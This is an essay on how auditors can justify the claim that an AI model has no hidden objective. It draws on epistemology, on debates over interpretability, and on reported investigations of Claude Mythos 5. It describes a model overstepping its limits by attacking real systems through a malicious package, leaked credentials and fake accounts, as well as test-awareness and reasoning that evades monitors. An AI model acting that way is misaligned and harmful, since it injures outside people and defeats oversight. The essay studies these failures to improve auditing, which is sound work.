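Ernest Sosa argued in "The Raft and the Pyramid" that foundationalists say experience justifies beliefs and coherentists say coherence does, but neither explains why. His answer is that both matter because people tend to reach the truth by using good faculties, such as sight, memory and sound reasoning. He later distinguished *animal knowledge*, which requires only that a reliable faculty produced the belief, from *reflective knowledge*, which also requires the believer to understand how they know. An engineer with a reliable probe might have animal knowledge about a model, but a regulator would want reflective knowledge.

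Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raised a difficulty for theories of this type in 1983. In their example, an evil demon gives someone the same experiences that we have, and she reasons about them as carefully as we do. Her faculties are unreliable, yet it seems wrong to call her beliefs unjustified. Sosa replied that her faculties would still be reliable in a world like ours. This reply does little to help an auditor, who wants to know whether the model being audited has learned to fool every tool used to inspect it.

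Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) examines how people come to have a reliable instrument, starting with a problem that faced the makers of early thermometers. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed a way to measure temperature, which was what they were trying to build. They began with the sense of touch, which is crude but usually ranks things correctly, and made tubes of liquid that rose in things that felt warmer. These instruments were steady enough to correct the sense of touch. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold, but the liquid in the tube stands at the same level in both cases.

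In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type, on the principle that a body has only one temperature at a time. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed closely, so Regnault preferred them. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists rely on an existing standard to build a better one, then use the new standard to correct the old. He regards the justification as coherentist, but of a kind that improves over time.

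Repeated correction might settle on the wrong answer, since instruments of one type can agree because they share an error. Chang accepts that iteration need not lead to the truth, and judges progress by qualities such as precision and consistency. Interpretability researchers also start from a worse position than the thermometer makers did, because people could feel heat before they could measure it, but nobody has a sense for hidden objectives. An audit may also lead developers to retrain the model, whereas measuring the boiling point of water doesn't change it.

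Crispin Wright asked whether some things need evidence at all. Every investigation takes something for granted, such as that the investigator is not dreaming. In "Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?" (2004), Wright argued that people are entitled to take such a thing for granted on two conditions. They must have no sufficient reason to think it false, and any attempt to justify it must rest on assumptions that are no more secure. What they are entitled to do is trust it, which for Wright means accepting it without evidence. (Burge's entitlement is a different notion, which concerns reliance on sources such as memory.)

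Critics such as Duncan Pritchard object that this kind of entitlement is practical. It may be sensible to keep investigating as if we were awake, but that gives us no reason to think we are. Whoever is right, Wright's conditions would not let a developer assume that a model does not recognise audits. Researchers already have evidence that models often recognise them, and researchers can investigate the question with methods whose assumptions are much more secure.

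### One claim, five standards

Applying all these views to the same safety claim, "this model has no hidden objective", makes their disagreements easier to see. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) asks nearly the same question, whether a model has an objective that it wouldn't admit to if asked directly. At the research organisation Transluce, Steinhardt plans to train an AI system on a large collection of experiments on another model so that the system can answer such questions. It would have to turn each question into a criterion that people can test, produce data that meets the criterion, and do so in a way that people can justifiably trust. The views below disagree about what would justify that trust.

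| View | Evidence that would be enough | What would overturn the claim | What to do when two methods conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical foundationalism | A deduction from beliefs that cannot be mistaken | Nothing, if the foundations really are certain | Rely on neither, since neither is certain |
| Modest foundationalism | Readings accepted at face value, with a justified belief that they make a hidden objective improbable | A defeater for a reading or for an inference from it | Keep both readings, and withhold judgement on the labels until one has better support |
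| Reliabilism | A clean result from a process that rarely misses hidden objectives in models like this one | Evidence that the process often misses them | Follow the method with the better record on cases of conflict |
| Coherentism | A close fit between the claim and everything else people believe about the model, including fresh readings | An anomaly that a hidden objective would explain better | Give up whichever belief costs the whole system least |
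| Foundherentism | Readings that fit the claim, support from beliefs that don't presuppose it, and few gaps in the evidence | A contrary reading, a hidden circle, or a large gap | Check each label against readings and beliefs that don't depend on it |

Nobody could meet the classical foundationalist standard. A researcher's most secure beliefs are about how a screen looks, and nothing about a model's objectives can be deduced from them. Under this standard, people also couldn't trust an aircraft or a colleague, so a model's failure to meet it doesn't count against the model in particular.

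A modest foundationalist can accept the readings easily and will spend most of the effort justifying the belief that connects them to the claim. Support for that belief comes from planted-fault tests and from reasons to think that natural faults resemble planted ones. A defeater can undermine either the readings or the label given to them. If a team discovers that its software was reading last month's model, it can no longer rely on the readings. If it learns that the probe does just as well on an untrained network, it can still accept the readings but has lost its justification for the label.

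For a reliabilist, a clean result from an unreliable method never justified the claim, even before anyone noticed the problem. If a team believes its probe despite an alarm from another method, the process that matters becomes "believe the probe when the other method disagrees". That rule could have a much worse record than "believe the probe", and few teams are likely to have tested it.

Some made-up numbers show how much can turn on this. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden objective. Method A detects 80% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models, while method B detects 50% and raises a false alarm on 10%. If A finds nothing and B raises an alarm, and the methods are conditionally independent, the odds of a hidden objective change by a factor of

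$$\frac{0.2}{0.95}\times\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 1.05.$$

The two results almost cancel out, so the probability stays at about 10%. If B's false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 10%, the factor would be about 10.5 and the probability would rise to 54%. Someone who followed the method with the higher detection rate would dismiss the alarm in both cases. Everyone except the classical foundationalist can use this calculation, but it requires a measured false-alarm rate, which can't be obtained from a test in which every model has a planted fault.

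Coherentists would consider much more evidence than the two methods provide. They would ask what the training data rewarded, whether the model behaves differently when it seems to think nobody is watching, and whether any known process could have produced the suspected objective. A single alarm might then be easiest to explain as a fault in the method. This is dangerous because a team can explain away one alarm after another, each time for a plausible reason, until no finding could count against the claim.

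Haack's requirement of independent support offers some protection against circular reasoning. Suppose researchers ask a model about its goals and treat its answers as true when labeling the training examples for a probe, which then finds no hidden objective. The labels were correct only if the model was honest about its goals, which is a large part of what the researchers wanted to establish, so the probe's result adds very little. A foundherentist can remove the support that came from the claim itself and see what is left. A coherentist can also object, but has to show how the circularity makes the whole system less coherent.

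### Why absence is hard to show

Some negative claims are easy to establish. Failing to see an elephant in a room is excellent evidence that none is there, because elephants are large, everyone knows what they look like, and the whole room can be seen in a moment. A hidden objective is harder to rule out, because researchers don't know what form it would take inside the model, can't inspect every part of the model in every situation, and may face a model that conceals it.

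The claim is also general, since it covers every situation in which people might use the model. Suppose auditors test $n$ conversations drawn at random from the model's real uses and find no failure. The highest failure rate $p$ that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million conversations takes about three million conversations without a failure. A model that failed at that rate would fail about a thousand times in a billion conversations. The calculation also assumes that future conversations resemble the sample. If a model would fail only after some event that has not happened yet, every conversation in the sample could be clean.

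Many people have hoped that interpretability would avoid this problem, because researchers could look for the objective itself instead of waiting for its effects. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear.
2. It would find it much harder to fake its internal computations.
3. So interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in such a model.

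Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once accepted this argument but argued against it in 2025. He grants that behaviour alone is poor evidence, but thinks interpretability can't meet the standard applied here to behavioural tests either.

Nanda gives several reasons. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and researchers can miss features or misread the ones they find. Researchers also lack a ground truth about what happens inside a model, so they measure progress by proxies of varying quality. Models seem to contain some clean structure, but also a long tail of half-learned rules and special cases. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but says he can't be sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that interpretability tools can't read them.

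The difficulty of proving a negative makes these problems worse. Even after many searches find no sign of deception, researchers may have missed it or left the relevant parts of the model unexamined. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule it out. He is more hopeful that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment where it exists. One well-supported finding could be enough for that.

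Nanda concludes that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for AI far more capable than people, unless research methods change greatly. He is not very confident of this, partly because he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He recommends that developers treat interpretability as one layer of defence among several. For example, a probe that takes little compute might check every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a slower method, such as another language model that reads the written reasoning. An inaccurate layer can still be useful if it tends to fail in different cases from the others.

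Nanda told Robert Wiblin much the same in interviews recorded that July. As Wiblin summarises it, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. Researchers can catch a concept they sometimes miss by watching more conversations, but that won't help if the concept that would expose a hidden objective is among the 10% they can never read.

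The other side replies that researchers should not settle for partial understanding. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares behavioural experiments to adding print statements to a faulty program, each of which gives the programmer a little information and may mislead them. Full mechanistic understanding would be like using a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that safety methods are more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to fail with some warning, if people know why they work.

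This kind of reply suits a general claim, because knowing the mechanism lets someone work out what it would do in a conversation unlike any already checked, where a list of clean conversations is little evidence. Gao also reports some progress. The "Mary and John" circuit from 2022 has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves out a large part of the network. Gao and colleagues can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They do this in models they trained from scratch to have sparse connections, so the comparison with an ordinary model is not exact, though Gao expects that researchers can extend the technique to existing models.

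In a comment on Gao's post, a critic asks what full understanding could mean, since a model contains far too much detail for one person to hold in mind. Even to answer one question, the person must show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong, which requires that same detail. If they settle for an answer that is just more robust than other methods can give, the critic sees little difference between the ambitious approach and the pragmatic one.

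Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest available tests of understanding, and sees this as room for the field to measure its progress. That is a good reason to fund the research, but developers who must decide now whether to trust a model can't yet get the kind of understanding that would answer Nanda. Another commenter makes a better case for pursuing that understanding anyway. Developers who use a partial signal to improve a model risk training the model to evade that signal, while deeper understanding might let them correct the underlying cause.

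### What two laboratories have chosen

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made Nanda's view its policy. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team would measure its progress by *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the real goal and have results that researchers can check. Nanda and colleagues also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail.

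Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on the autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a small number of features. The researchers could not tell from a better score what the features were good for. They learned more from a proxy task, where they had predicted that a probe built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe. For the most part, it didn't.

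The main example of the new approach came from Anthropic, whose behavioural tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a misalignment rate of 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They used an internal method to correct a behavioural one, much as scientists used thermometers to correct the sense of touch. This did not require a full account of the model, but the correction was only partial, so the 8% figure does not measure how the model behaves when it is unaware of being tested.

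Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now prioritises research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise. Two of its aims are to detect misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour.

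One of Lindsey's reasons is that the other layers are getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If written reasoning reveals less of a model's thinking, a method that reads activations becomes more valuable even if its accuracy stays the same. Its errors also become more serious, because people have fewer ways to catch them.

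### What rested on each method in one investigation

Another of Lindsey's reasons is that developers increasingly have to explain incidents after they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) is a detailed example. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve secret information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a real security company's database.

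In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic's first report, in July, therefore said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had withdrawn this explanation, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said it believed. The later assessment combined several methods:

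| Method | What it found | What rested on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the actions and written reasoning | The model explained signs of the real internet as parts of a simulation | The account of what it did and how it justified this |
| Showing the evidence to fresh copies of the model | They judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems, while the original had clearly done so in only 1% of its actions | The conclusion that its reasoning was biased |
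| Pausing the transcript to ask questions | It admitted a possible real impact in up to 88% of answers near the decision to publish, and in almost none when it published | The conclusion that its stated confidence didn't simply follow the evidence |
| Editing the transcript and rerunning the model | Signs of a real system raised the share of reruns that said the target might be real from 11% to 88%, but about 45% acted outside the exercise either way | The conclusion that the model was reckless |
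| Reading activations | In 44 of the 234 actions where it called its surroundings simulated, the descriptions indicated that they were real | A weak suggestion that its statements didn't fully reflect its internal state |

The last row comes from natural language autoencoders. Anthropic also used a *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words of doubt such as "perhaps" had raised scores at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Both results are consistent with the model having doubts it did not express, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own.

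When the model answered questions by insisting that its actions were harmless, some descriptions of its activations referred to "building a justification for continuing". The phrase might simply describe the text, since the model was then writing an argument that its environment was simulated, or it might mean that the model knew it was making excuses. Anthropic found a stable signal of this kind in only 103 of 2,430 answers.

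The findings of bias and recklessness would still stand without the interpretability results. Those results owe much of their credibility to the other methods, since Anthropic notes that they point in the same direction as the follow-up questions. A coherentist would be comfortable with this, and so would a weak foundationalist who gave the activation readings a little credibility of their own. But interpretability contributes the least to the case, which would disappoint someone who hoped it would supply the foundations.

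Anthropic says it most trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, since the company drew a wrong conclusion from the written reasoning in July. Experience with a method justifies trusting it only if people have had chances to find out when they were wrong. Rerunning edited transcripts depends much less on the model's honesty, and it did the most to overturn the original explanation.

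Even that evidence should be interpreted cautiously. When Anthropic inserted a line explicitly stating that the server was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. So the model did respond to evidence, but only when the evidence was unmistakable. The edited transcripts also contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have made further misconduct more likely. Language models graded most of the experiments, so grader bias could affect several rows of the table at once. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, where such bias should largely cancel out.

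A separate incident provides a partial check. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a similar exercise, but this time deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute then edited the summary the model kept of its work and let the model continue in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

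After about four edits indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. With 16 edits it still attacked in every run, but when the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they would say that attacking harmed real people. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports "motivated reasoning", which is close to Anthropic's finding of bias.

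This agreement came from a different organisation studying a different incident, and it did not depend on reading the model's activations. It was not fully independent, because the two groups shared their findings as they worked and both relied on edited transcripts. Still, two sets of experiments now support the finding that a model can give the right answer when questioned and do the wrong thing when working. That finding counts against any audit that consists mainly of asking a model what it would do.

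Both investigations were attempts to explain known misconduct. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company also found that some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning would have led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Its live monitors would have caught the incident, which is the kind of result Nanda's layers are meant to produce.

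In its September assessment, Anthropic also makes a negative claim, that it found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. To support the wider claim that no other incident was as severe, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a set that turned out to include a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is good evidence that the records contain no fifth break-in of the same kind, but the scan would probably have missed a model that pursued a hidden objective without using the internet.
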